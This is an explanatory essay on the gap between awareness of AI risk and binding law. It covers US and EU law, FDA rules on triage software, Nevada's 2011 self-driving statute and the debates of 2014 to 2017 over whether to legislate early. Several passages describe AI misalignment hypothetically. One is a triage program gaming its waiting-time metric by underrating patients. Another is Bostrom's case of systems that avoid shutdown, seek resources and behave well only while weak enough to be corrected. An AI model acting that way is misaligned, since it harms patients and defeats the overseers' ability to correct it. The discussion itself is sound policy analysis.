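# Why AI remains largely unregulated: the gap between awareness of AI risk and binding law

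## What does it mean to say that AI is unregulated?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work people ordinarily do by thinking, such as reading an X-ray, translating a letter or writing a program. By 2015, warnings that very capable systems could endanger people were widely known, yet almost no law addressed that danger. In the United States, home to many of the leading developers, no federal legislation regulating AI had passed by January 2026, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

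A company that sells an AI product in the United States has to obey many laws, most of them older than the product, so whether AI counts as unregulated depends a lot on what "regulation" means. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman notes in *We, the Robots?* that the word can mean anything from all control over behaviour to the detailed rules a government issues under a statute, and that Americans often use it for a burden on free markets. He settles on public control of a set of activities, which includes taxes, subsidies and the accreditation of professions. The narrower idea of binding law is more useful for discussing the danger from advanced AI. A binding law is a rule that a public body makes or authorises and that carries a legal sanction for breaking it.

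### Four kinds of rule

General law binds everyone, whatever tools they use. Under negligence law, a person who owes others a duty of care must pay for injuries caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under product liability law, the manufacturer of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, often without proof that anyone was careless. Discrimination law forbids employers to reject applicants for their race, whether a manager or a program does the sorting, and consumer protection law forbids sellers to deceive buyers about what a product can do. In April 2023 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, joined the Justice Department and two other federal agencies in a statement promising to apply such laws to automated systems. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

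Some people argue that existing law is enough. A researcher who builds software for robots and drones wrote in The Conversation that drones already have to follow aviation rules and self-driving cars traffic rules, that existing law covers a robot that accidentally injures someone, and that further regulation could slow down highly beneficial work. He allowed that lawmakers may need to refine the rules on who is responsible for an AI system's actions. Supporters of more regulation also tend to start from existing law, but a law can cover AI for years before any official uses it that way. Klarman and Conner (2024), in *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, describe enforcing current laws as the one thing everyone seems to agree on. They add that too few people had worked out which laws apply, which left regulators uninformed.

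Sector law governs a single industry, such as medical devices, aircraft, cars or banking, usually through a specialised agency. It applies to AI used in that industry. A program that steers a car falls under vehicle law, just as brakes do.

AI-specific law is law about AI or some type of AI. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. In the United States, such laws come mainly from the states. The Legal 500 (2026) reports that these state laws were still in effect in June 2026 and that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

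Soft law consists of pledges, principles, guidelines and standards that no court or agency can enforce as such, and a great deal of it covers AI. *From Ethics to Law* (Chesterman, 2023) lists statements of principle from companies, engineering bodies, the OECD, UNESCO and the Pope, nearly all from 2016 onwards. Almost every one written since 2018 covers the same six themes: human control, transparency, safety, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy. Chesterman questions whether these statements were needed. Accountability, non-discrimination and privacy mostly amount to obeying laws that most countries already have, and safety largely restates product liability. On his reading, only transparency and human control might restrict developers more than existing law does. The gravest warnings about AI concern keeping control of it, so one of the two principles with the least law behind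 it is the one those warnings are about.

### Before release and after harm

Rules also differ in when they apply. An ex ante rule, such as a requirement to pass a test or get a licence or approval, applies before someone builds or releases a product. An ex post rule, such as liability, applies after harm occurs. For example, a driving test is ex ante and a lawsuit over a crash is ex post.

Ex post rules influence a product's design from the beginning, because a firm that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. An agency that enforces discrimination or consumer protection law can also act on a violation without waiting for the victim to sue. But an ex post system doesn't require the developer to show a public body that the product is safe enough before releasing it. That may be tolerable when injuries are limited, traceable and within the developer's means to compensate.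 It is much less tolerable when the harm might be irreversible or larger than any company could pay for.

### A hospital triage program

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that reads the vital signs and nurse's notes for each patient arriving in the emergency department and decides who should see a doctor first. The program rates a woman with an unusual heart attack as non-urgent. She waits four hours and suffers lasting damage.

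In the United States, the rule that applied before release came from sector law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress has excluded software that supports clinical decisions only if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in detail. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from ordinary medical information. It must give a health professional recommendations rather than directives. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

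The triage program fails the last test. A nurse with a full waiting room has no time to check the reasoning, and the FDA notes that people rely more on automated suggestions when they have to act fast. The FDA still lists as devices an algorithm that indicates whether to send a stroke patient to a major stroke centre and a program that raises an alarm for sepsis. Small differences in purpose decide such cases. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, it is a device, and the agency intends to focus its oversight on it.

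So the company had to satisfy device law, which for many products means clearance or approval before sale. The guidance is soft law, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the statute, which is binding. When the FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, its commissioner presented the change as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, found that many existing policies survived and found no fundamental deregulatory shift.

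The other laws are enforced after release. The patient can sue the hospital for negligence if its staff relied on the program when a careful nurse would not have, and she can sue the manufacturer for a defective product. If the program regularly underrated patients of one race, discrimination law may apply. If the company advertised an accuracy it had never measured, the FTC can bring a case. All these duties existed on the day of release, but none required the company to submit the program for inspection.

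### A model with no fixed use

Instead of a specialised program, the nurse might use a general-purpose model that also drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about tax. The most capable of these are called frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation (2023)*, an early and detailed proposal for governing them, defines them as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

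Whether device law applies to software depends on what the software is *intended* for, a word that appears in all four criteria. A developer that offers a general assistant does not clearly intend it for triage. If the nurse types in the symptoms anyway, the hospital has made it a medical tool, and the developer may never learn of it. General law still applies, but a court would have to divide the blame among the developer, the hospital, the nurse and perhaps a second company that built a product on the model.

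Sector law becomes relevant again when a company packages the model for a medical purpose. The FDA considers software that gives medical recommendations to patients, rather than professionals, to meet the definition of a device, although it chooses not to enforce the requirements for some functions. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, including advice on how urgently to seek care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports the first independent safety evaluation of the tool. The evaluation appeared in February, when the public already had access to the tool.

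The researchers wrote 60 patient cases and presented each to the tool under 16 conditions, for 960 responses in all. Three physicians independently judged how urgent each case was. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the tool did well on cases of moderate urgency but rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent. Because these were written cases, the results don't measure how many real patients were harmed, but a required independent test before launch could have caught this kind of error.

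Instead of regulating how AI is used, a legislature could regulate the model itself, whatever people do with it, or the company that makes it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a case for regulating the company, on the grounds that rules tied to uses or models may miss the most distinctive risks of frontier development, and that American law already supervises whole firms in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. Even rules written for AI can be hard to apply to models rather than products. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the Act's definition of a serious incident centres on AI systems and fits frontier models badly.

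### Hostile machines and misaligned goals

The popular picture of dangerous AI is a machine that hates people. The article in The Conversation opens with heavily armed robots that might take over the world and enslave or exterminate humanity. Chesterman traces this picture back through *Frankenstein* to the myth of Prometheus.

Researchers describe a different concern, misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. The system does not have to hate anyone. In a mild case, suppose the company trains the triage program to shorten the recorded waiting times of urgent patients. Training may then reward the program for rating difficult patients as non-urgent, because their waits drop out of the figures. Nobody chose that goal, but staff can notice the pattern and switch the program off. The worry about losing control is about systems that people can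 no longer reliably stop this way, because they act on their own for long periods, have access to computers and money, and have learned goals in training that human correction would interfere with. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, describes making AI systems reliably follow human goals as an open research problem.

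Armies, police forces, aviation authorities and the criminal law already deal with armed attacks, so governments would know roughly who should handle a hostile robot. No institution is as clearly responsible for misalignment. AI Now Institute's *I. Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* describes how agencies derive their powers over AI from particular applications. Misalignment, however, is a property of the model and carries over into every application. It can also arise in training, when there is no product on sale and no injured person to bring a case. The FDA can ask whether a model sorts patients correctly, but it has no particular reason to ask whether the same model would resist being shut down while running a company's servers.

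The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (July 2024) examined whether existing statutes would let the US federal government track and license the development and spread of frontier models and the hardware behind them. It reviewed eleven groups of powers, deliberately including far-fetched ones, and its short answer was "no". The better candidates each covered only part of this work. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the President demand information from industry. Export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but they generally do not cover software that its maker has published openly. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that debate has focused on what the rules should be and too little on the institutions and tools needed to make and apply them. One of her examples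 is as basic as a register of frontier models.

The executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 scatters responsibility across the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine tasks in the order under eight lead bodies, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's personnel office. The order's review of new frontier models before release is voluntary and concerns their usefulness for cyberattack and defence. The government can act against a particular model. According to the same analysis, the administration required Anthropic, a leading developer, to suspend access to one with advanced cyber capabilities. But suspending one model because of its hacking ability falls far short of a standing duty on every developer to find out whether its systems will stay under control.

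### The claim in its precise form

"Largely unregulated" here means that for most of AI's history, no law required developers to assess or reduce the danger of losing control of it. Other laws have always applied to AI. A hospital that uses AI has duties to its patients, for example, but those duties do not bind the developer. A country could also have strict rules on biased hiring software and still fit the description, because those rules address a different danger.

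"Required", in the claim, means a specific duty that applies before the harm and that a public authority can enforce. Negligence law already requires reasonable care against foreseeable harm, and a court could in principle hold that this includes harm from AI, which researchers have publicly foreseen for years. But that duty does not oblige a developer to carry out any particular assessment or show one to a public body, and in practice a lawsuit for damages has to wait until someone is hurt.

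The exceptions, such as the EU's AI Act, are recent. In the United States, the nearest federal attempt was an October 2023 executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers of certain powerful models report on their training, security and adversarial test results. The order did not require developers to act on the test results, and the reporting requirement lapsed when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

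## What warnings and what laws existed by the mid-2010s?

In 2011, three years before the best-known warnings about advanced AI, Nevada became the first American state to authorise self-driving cars. More laws about self-driving cars on public roads followed over the next six years. The warnings also multiplied, but they were about systems that might outthink people at almost everything, and governments responded to them with inquiries and reports.

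### Nevada, 2011

Nevada's bill began as two requests, which a committee of the state Assembly combined. A lobbyist for General Motors presented one, which gave parking privileges to electric cars, and David Goldwater presented the other, which covered self-driving cars, for Google. Goldwater also represented two taxi companies. According to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2011), he had told the same committee earlier that afternoon that he would be wary of putting his parents in any unregulated vehicle. When he presented Google's request, he asked members to imagine a state that could put its law in place before the technology arrived, and argued that companies would move there. He wanted no grants or new tax breaks, and nobody spoke against the bill.

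Nevada's AB 511 passed in June 2011, by 20 votes to 1 in the Senate and 36 to 6 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *NV AB511* (2011). It told the Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for self-driving cars. The legislature's *2013 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2013) required those rules to cover insurance, minimum safety standards, the areas where companies could test, and the requirements a car must meet before anyone drives it on a highway. This is binding law that applies before any harm occurs. The department had drafted its *Proposed Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2011) by October.

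The *2011 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2011) also defined artificial intelligence, as the use of computers to make a machine duplicate or mimic human behaviour. That definition alone would cover a chess program. Its breadth did little harm because the duties applied only to motor vehicles that used AI, sensors and satellite positioning to drive themselves, according to the digest in *Nevada Autonomous Vehicle Legislation*.

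### Did the state laws restrict self-driving cars?

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith concluded in *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (2014) that a computer could probably already drive a car lawfully, because everything is permitted unless prohibited. If so, Nevada's law added conditions to something companies could already do. Smith later criticized such laws for this, saying in Stanford CIS's *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat* that specific legal frameworks make the rules more onerous.

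In *Developing Autonomous Vehicle Policy in New Hampshire*, Dartmouth students Libby, Kamath and Rao (2017) warned the state's legislature that without legislation, self-driving cars could operate with no restriction. Florida's legislators had noticed in 2012 that their state neither prohibited nor regulated the technology. By January 2017, nine states and the District of Columbia had enacted 26 bills on self-driving cars. Of the 66 bills the students examined, 13 required $5 million of insurance, while Michigan required $10 million. Eleven of the bills held whoever activated the car responsible as its operator, even if that person was not inside it.

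But states passed these laws mostly to attract the industry, and soon began to loosen some of the conditions. Florida repealed its $5 million insurance requirement, and Nevada considered dropping the special driver's licence endorsement it had created in 2011. In April 2016 Florida also allowed cars to travel with no human driver, and the Michigan Senate soon passed a similar bill. Supporters of both wanted an edge over other states, according to E&E News' *States race to let autonomous cars drive alone*. *25 States Where Substantially Similar Authorizations are Law*, a list submitted to the Maryland General Assembly, shows how widely such permission later spread. The early acts are therefore better described as conditional permission than as an attempt to hold the technology back.

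Congress did even less. PropertyCasualty360's *Autonomous vehicle regulations* (2017) reports that the federal transport statute then in force neither defined autonomous vehicles nor regulated them. The federal road safety agency had issued nonbinding guidelines in September 2016, and its ordinary safety standards for motor vehicles still applied.

### *Superintelligence* and RoboLaw, 2014

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every field. He distinguished systems that think faster than people, systems that combine many minds, and systems that think better, and argued that any one of these could create the other two (recounted in Gurkaynak, Yilmaz and Haksever, *Stifling artificial intelligence*, 2016). Bostrom was concerned about misalignment. A highly intelligent system could have almost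 any goal, and for most goals it would help to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Such a system might also behave well during testing only because it was still weak enough for people to correct.

Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems was among those who had already published warnings about intelligent machines, in *Wired* in April 2000, but much more famous people took up the subject in 2014. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT in October that AI was probably the biggest existential threat, and that he increasingly favoured some regulatory oversight, perhaps international. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in January 2015 that he too was concerned about superintelligence. Of the three, only Musk mentioned regulation. According to *Is the Legal World Ready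 for AI?* (Conn, 2016), such warnings prompted the lawyer Matt Scherer to begin his research on AI law.

RoboLaw, a European study of robots and the law, brought together lawyers, engineers and philosophers in 2012. It cost €1.9 million, of which the European Commission paid €1.4 million. The team released its guidelines on 22 September 2014 and presented them at the European Parliament two days later, according to Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014).

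The researchers found no robot-specific regulation in the countries they surveyed, but many other laws applied to robots. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes rules on dangerous machinery, product liability and data protection, as well as British copyright law on computer-generated works. Factory robots work in controlled spaces among trained staff, but the researchers expected that robots in homes, hospitals and streets would need new safety regulations.

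They did not want a general law, though. Andrea Bertolini, a member of the project, wrote in Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014) that the word "robot" comes from fiction and covers things as different as a prosthesis and a vacuum cleaner. The team therefore wrote separate recommendations for driverless vehicles, prostheses, surgical robots and robot companions. Some of this advice would have made the law less strict. A company that had to pay for all damage caused by a robotic limb might never develop one, so Bertolini suggested finding a way to compensate victims without always holding the producer liable.

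Bertolini also denied that law lags behind technology. He argued that if someone invented a time machine tomorrow and the first traveller failed to return, the traveller's spouse could sue the inventors under existing law. That is true, but the spouse could sue only after the traveller was lost.

On long-term risk, Bertolini thought a robot that sets its own goals was science fiction. He added that nobody should want one, since people build robots to do as they are told. This doesn't really answer Bostrom, who worried that developers trying to build an obedient system might produce one with the wrong goals.

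### The open letter of January 2015

From 2 to 4 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit then run by volunteers, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. On 11 January it announced its open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015). The letter recommended more research on making AI systems do what people want. It did not propose a statute, an agency or any limit on development.

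More than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Hawking, Musk and many leading AI researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, also signed, as did Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The list showed that people in the field as well as outsiders took the subject seriously. But the signatures are weaker evidence of alarm than they look, because the letter referred to "potential pitfalls" and never mentioned extinction, so people who thought the danger remote could sign it comfortably. LeCun, for example, has long dismissed the fear that AI will take over.

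*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), the longer document attached to the letter, does discuss law, as a subject for research. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the first draft. They noted that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual US road deaths, carmakers might receive 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks, and asked what legal framework would best secure the benefit. They mentioned a proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission without endorsing it. They also listed criteria for judging AI policies, such as whether officials could verify compliance, whether the policy would reduce risk, and whether it could adapt as circumstances changed.

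"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) compared research on long-term AI safety to home insurance. Researchers disagreed widely about whether AI would surpass people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future, but few would confidently call the chance negligible, given that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. The paper argued that a non-negligible chance was enough to justify a modest investment in safety research, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. The same reasoning could support a modest legal duty, such as telling a public body about dangerous test results, but the paper did not propose one.

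On 15 January Musk announced a $10 million donation for grants to fund the kind of research the letter had called for, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

### Three reports and a Senate hearing, 2016

*Tackling problems, harvesting benefits* (Folberth, Jahnel and colleagues, 2022) dates the start of the wider debate on AI regulation to 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo was in the news for beating professionals at the board game Go and a driver died in a Tesla that was partly driving itself. Its search for peer-reviewed articles that took a broad view of AI and proposed regulatory instruments found one from 2016 and 31 from 2019. The search left out books, reports and work on single sectors such as cars, so it undercounts the proposals that existed. Still, a legislator who wanted a general AI bill in 2016 had few scholarly proposals to start from.

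Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its first report in September 2016. The panel, mostly academics and industry researchers, advised against regulating AI in general, on the grounds that AI is not one thing and its risks differ between fields. It recommended that governments acquire technical expertise at every level. It saw no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The report covered life in a typical North American city up to 2030, so dangers that might emerge later were largely outside its scope.

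The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October, after five public workshops and a request for comments. Most commenters advised against broad regulation of AI research or practice at that time. The White House recommended adapting existing rules instead, such as those for cars and aircraft. In *Artificial Intelligence and the ‘Good Society’*, Cath, Wachter and colleagues compared this approach to fitting round pegs into square holes, and thought that relying on self-regulation would favour industry.

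The White House expected general AI to be at least decades away, and it argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified. This argument is convincing for research funding and for monitoring progress, both of which the White House recommended. It is less convincing for a duty to test systems before release, which would be much more valuable if the fears were justified. The White House wanted officials to watch for milestones in AI, but it attached no legal consequence to reaching one.

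In the same week, the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee said it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" for AI, but insisted that careful scrutiny begin at once. It proposed a standing commission at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, to develop principles for AI and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress. The committee's report came closer than any other official report of 2016 to preparing for rules on AI development itself, though it left those rules to the proposed commission. Cath and colleagues observed that the committee seemed to have visited only one AI company, DeepMind.

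On 30 November, a subcommittee chaired by Senator Ted Cruz held the first US Senate hearing on AI. Witnesses came from Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and OpenAI, then a year-old research lab. They mainly wanted support for research and for training more people in the field. A hearing collects testimony and makes no formal recommendations, and this one did not lead to a general AI law.

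### The European Parliament and Elon Musk, 2017

The European Parliament asked for more than any of these bodies. Its resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, called on the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose common definitions of smart robots and set criteria for registering advanced ones. It also asked the Commission to consider having an EU agency run the register. Parliament considered it essential to guarantee human control over intelligent machines at all times, which is the subject of the gravest warnings.

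Most of this was still far from a rule for developers of general AI. Neither the resolution nor the code of conduct for engineers that came with it was binding. Parliament thought civil liability was the appropriate place to start, given the stage the technology had reached, and wanted a gradual approach that would not stifle innovation. Its list of a smart robot's characteristics included "at least a minor physical support", which seems to exclude a program running in a data centre.

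Parliament also softened its language on long-term risk. The May 2016 draft warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and, if people were unprepared, threaten their ability to control it and even human survival. The final text kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, though Parliament asked the Commission and national governments to encourage research into long-term risks.

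In July, Musk spoke to American state governors at their summer meeting in Rhode Island and called for AI to be regulated. He told them it was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. He argued that governments usually regulate after something has gone badly wrong, and that with AI this would be too late. He made a fairly modest proposal for an agency that would first learn what developers were doing and then write rules. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, replied that he still didn't understand what regulations Musk had in mind beyond slowing down. His objection was fair, because companies had come to the states with a specific request about self-driving cars, whereas Musk wanted an agency to work out the rules later.

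Congress also treated cars separately from AI in general. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have created a federal framework for autonomous vehicles, but it never became law. In December members of both parties introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, which covered AI in general and defined artificial general intelligence. It would have set up an advisory committee in the Commerce Department to study issues such as jobs, bias and competitiveness. The bill included no safety duties for developers, and it never received a vote.

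### What a developer had to do in 2016

In 2016, no law in the United States or Europe required a company to register a system, test it for dangerous behaviour, report on it or obtain permission just because it was AI. This included systems trained to learn many different tasks, which DeepMind and OpenAI hoped to build. Oxford Analytica's *Artificial intelligence will challenge regulators*, written around the end of 2017, found "scant legislation in any jurisdiction" on developing or using AI.

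European data protection law was the closest thing to an exception. A 1995 directive limited fully automated decisions about people, and the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU adopted in April 2016 and applied from May 2018, strengthened those limits. These limits cover simple automated scoring as well as AI, but they bind whoever makes the decision, such as a bank that refuses a mortgage, so a laboratory could train a general AI system without falling under them.

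The lack of legal duties probably did little harm at the time. AlphaGo could only play Go, and there was no superintelligence to test for safety. Even Gurkaynak and colleagues, who thought regulation premature, wanted researchers to look for the point at which AI would become a genuine concern. None of the official bodies set a legal duty to take effect at that point.

But if the same company had tested its system in a car on a Nevada road, state law would have required it to have insurance or a bond. The company would also have had to meet requirements for safety and control, which had their own sections in the *2015 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2015).

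## Was it too early to legislate?

Some people who wanted to leave AI unregulated in 2016 still thought it could be dangerous. Gurkaynak and colleagues, two lawyers at an Istanbul firm and a third at IBM Turkey, accepted that a very capable system could do great damage while pursuing an innocent goal. They imagined a system that protects a pine plantation from foreign spores by wiping out all the flying insects in the area. They still concluded that regulation at that stage "would be perverse".

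### The case for waiting

Their paper ranges widely, but the main argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence was so distant in 2016 that nobody could predict how it would behave. A person who tried was like a chimpanzee guessing why a human crushes an onion.
2. Rules for a technology that does not exist are therefore guesses, and may block useful work while missing the danger.
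3. Restrictions would forfeit large benefits. These might even include survival, since most species that ever lived are extinct and AI could help people avoid the same fate.
4. People will be able to tell when AI becomes a genuine danger, and they will still have time to pass laws.
5. So legislators should wait until AI passes a "threshold ability test".

The argument depends mainly on premise 4, which the paper never states outright. The first three premises show that early law has drawbacks, but not that waiting is better. Waiting is the better choice if a clear warning will come in good time, because legislators will know more and will have lost little. But if the warning comes late, waiting could be a disaster even if the first three premises are true.

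Gurkaynak and colleagues themselves gave some reasons to doubt premise 4. They reported that most AI scientists expected human-level AI to turn into superintelligence very quickly. They also warned that people, who tend to expect steady rather than exponential progress, might not notice superintelligence until it had arrived.

Premise 2 is convincing for some laws but not others. A legislature has to guess which research is dangerous in order to ban it, but needs much less guesswork to make developers tell a public body what their systems can do. The three lawyers objected specifically to precautionary restrictions. They accepted essential safety standards like those for cars, and they wanted regulation that would support research on safe goals for AI.

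Others set a standard that would have ruled out even a modest duty to report. The American Action Forum's *Which Policies Will Foster the Growth of Artificial Intelligence?* (2016) recommended that governments intervene only when the benefits are demonstrable. The benefit of a reporting duty is very hard to demonstrate in advance, because it consists of information that nobody has yet.

### Weaver's call to legislate "early and often"

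John Frank Weaver, a lawyer who writes about AI, wanted legislators to start regulating AI at once. In a 2014 Slate article, *We Need to Pass Legislation on Artificial Intelligence Early and Often*, he praised California for insisting on a steering wheel and brakes in Google's self-driving test cars. State law required a test driver to be able to take over if the system failed, and Google had claimed that an on/off button was enough.

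Weaver argued from history that legislators had less time with each new technology. New machines made a large American middle class possible, but in his view it also depended on minimum wages, child labour laws and workplace safety rules, which took about 100 years. He counted about 30 years between factory robots and Amazon, and about 20 between the internet and autonomous devices. He was concerned about jobs and quality of life rather than superintelligence, so this history is weak evidence about losing control of AI. It does suggest that people can suffer when laws come late, even if the technology turns out well.

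Adam Thierer, who opposes most advance regulation of technology, replied ten days later in *Problems with Precautionary Principle-Minded Tech Regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission* (Technology Liberation Front, 2014). He accepted that some problems might need rules in advance, but wanted governments to exhaust other remedies first, such as education and transparency. He argued that always basing policy on worst-case scenarios would prevent the best outcomes.

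Thierer also found a contradiction in Weaver's argument that legislators should get ahead of the technology because it would almost certainly develop faster than anyone could legislate. If the technology does develop that fast, getting ahead of it looks impossible unless the law stops innovation altogether. But the two claims conflict only if the law has to describe the technology in detail. Nevada's 2011 act left most of the detail to a state department, and a duty to report accidents can stay the same while the products change.

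Thierer's worry about specialised agencies is harder to answer. The law professor Ryan Calo had just proposed a Federal Robotics Commission that would, at least at first, only advise other parts of government. Thierer expected such a body to gain real powers and the largest companies to gain influence over it. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which helped US airlines run their industry as a cartel until reformers abolished it. This is a good reason to design an agency carefully but a weaker reason to wait, because an industry usually has more money and more lobbyists once it has grown.

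### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, had described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must recognize or foresee them and be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought these conditions rarely held at the same time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage that appears in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is apparent, change has become slow and expensive.

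His example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time the harms were obvious, so much else depended on cars that they had become difficult to change. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this knowledge comes late because a technology's effects become evident only as people build it into products and use it on a large scale.

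The dilemma gives Weaver less support than it first seems to, because half of it is that early legislators will not know what to do. Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, not acting early as such. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that his other remedies included keeping several technical options open so that society does not come to rely on one.

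Laws can be easy to correct too, as Florida showed when it repealed its insurance requirement for self-driving cars. Some decisions about AI are much harder to undo. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies. Loss of control over AI is the extreme case, because people would lose the ability to correct the mistake.

Croy objected that this kind of flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, so some prediction is unavoidable. He thought this was less of a problem than Collingridge believed, because knowledge comes in degrees. In 1990 people could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the effects of cars.

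AI in 2016 was somewhere between these two cases. Nick Bostrom and others had already described the harm they feared and how it might happen, which nobody had done for leaded petrol in 1908. But they lacked a reliable estimate of how likely it was, or when it might happen. What they knew seems enough to justify some cheap and reversible precautions, but not to choose which research to forbid.

### Which ability would have triggered the law?

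Gurkaynak and colleagues never named the ability that would trigger legislation. They described the threshold both as the point where AI's concrete disadvantages might offset its demonstrated contribution to welfare and as the point where AI becomes a competitor with the human mind. A narrow program for designing viruses could meet the first description while falling far short of the second.

The first description also favours waiting, because the benefits of AI accumulate visibly while a disaster that has not happened yet does not count as "concrete". AI could therefore stay below the threshold for years while the chance of a disaster rose.

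The paper does contain one possible test. In 2016, Apple's assistant Siri could at best find links to people's reviews when asked to review the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The paper used this example to show how far AI had to go at tasks that people find simple. In 2026, any leading chatbot can write the review in seconds. A law triggered by this ability would have been in force for years, even though the ability threatens hardly anyone.

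A reader in 2016 might have preferred the Turing test as a trigger for legal duties. In that test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a March 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which several language models passed for human more than half the time. It also cites a 2023 report that a model had scored in the 90th percentile on the US bar exam. In 2016, both results would have seemed like serious competition with the human mind. No legislature had tied a duty to either test, so passing them had no legal effect. Both would have been poor triggers anyway, because neither result shows whether a model would resist correction, though a machine that passes for human could help people commit fraud.

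A third possible trigger for legislation is human-level ability at every intellectual task, which is how Gurkaynak and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence. This trigger could easily come too late, though almost everyone in 2016 would have accepted that AI deserved legal attention by the time it reached that level. A system that excelled at a few things, such as hacking and deception, could be dangerous while still worse than people at many others. And if superintelligence follows soon after human-level AI, as most scientists were then said to expect, legislators would have very little time left.

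A threshold works better when it measures a specific danger. By 2026 hacking ability had served as a threshold in practice at least once, when the US administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model. A 2016 law could have named hacking ability without predicting how the model would work.

But someone with enough access has to test each model for the ability. Developers know much more about their models than outsiders do, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this imbalance among the main obstacles to good policy. A government that sincerely wanted to wait for a threshold would therefore have to require developers to measure and report what their systems could do before any system crossed it. A requirement introduced in 2016 would have revealed little at first, but it would have been in force while models went from failing at film reviews to passing the bar exam.

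### Is general law enough?

By 2026 it was hard to argue that AI was too primitive to regulate, and the case for restraint had changed. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks legislators should seldom write laws for a particular technology, even a mature one, because general law already covers most of the harm. He argues that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

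One of Dickinson's examples is defamation. ChatGPT wrongly stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law has never required a human author, only someone who publishes the false statement and is at fault. Dickinson cites a phone company that faced liability for libel because its directory printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear".

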